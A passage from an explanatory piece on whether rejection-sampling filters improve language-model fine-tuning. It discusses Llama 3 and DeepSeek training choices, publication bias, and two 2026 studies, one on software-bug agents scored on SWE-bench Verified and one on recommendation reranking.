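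DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation takes so long, and it suggests rejection sampling as one possible remedy. The slow scoring is a reason to use a fixed dataset here, even though a program does the scoring.

### Measuring the filter on its own

All these developers changed several things at once, which makes it hard to trace a gain to one step. Meta also averaged the parameters of Llama 3 models trained on different data or with different settings, which makes it harder still. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that there is little published guidance on how to choose the prompts and the reward model, or where rejection sampling should come in the training sequence. Developers also mostly describe recipes for models they decided to release, and a filter that did nothing is unlikely to appear in such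 a report. The number of successful pipelines is therefore weak evidence of how often filtering works.

Research groups have more reason to test the filter separately. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used recorded attempts to train an agent to fix software bugs. Leaving out attempts that failed the tests raised the share of solved problems on SWE-bench Verified by 2.4%. The paper's own method keeps the failed attempts and uses a language model to judge each step. Training ignores the loss on bad steps but leaves them in the context, so the agent can learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. This raised the share by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

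If these figures are percentage points, the filter added 12 solved problems out of the benchmark's 500, and judging the steps added another six or seven. The standard error of a single score is about two points, so the advantage of judging the steps over the plain filter could be chance. The filter's gain is modest even if it is real.

*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) reports no benefit from training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on its own filtered responses. The model had to reorder a list of recommendations so that the item the user had chosen came first. For each of 6,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model wrote eight responses, and the filter kept the first one that put the right item on top. No checkpoint trained on the accepted responses beat the starting model on the development set.

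Luck may be part of the reason. If a list had ten items, a random order would put the right one first 10% of the time, and at least one of eight random orders would do so 57% of the time. The filter would then accept many responses whose reasoning had nothing to do with the result. Sampling more responses would make this worse, since almost every prompt would get a lucky one.
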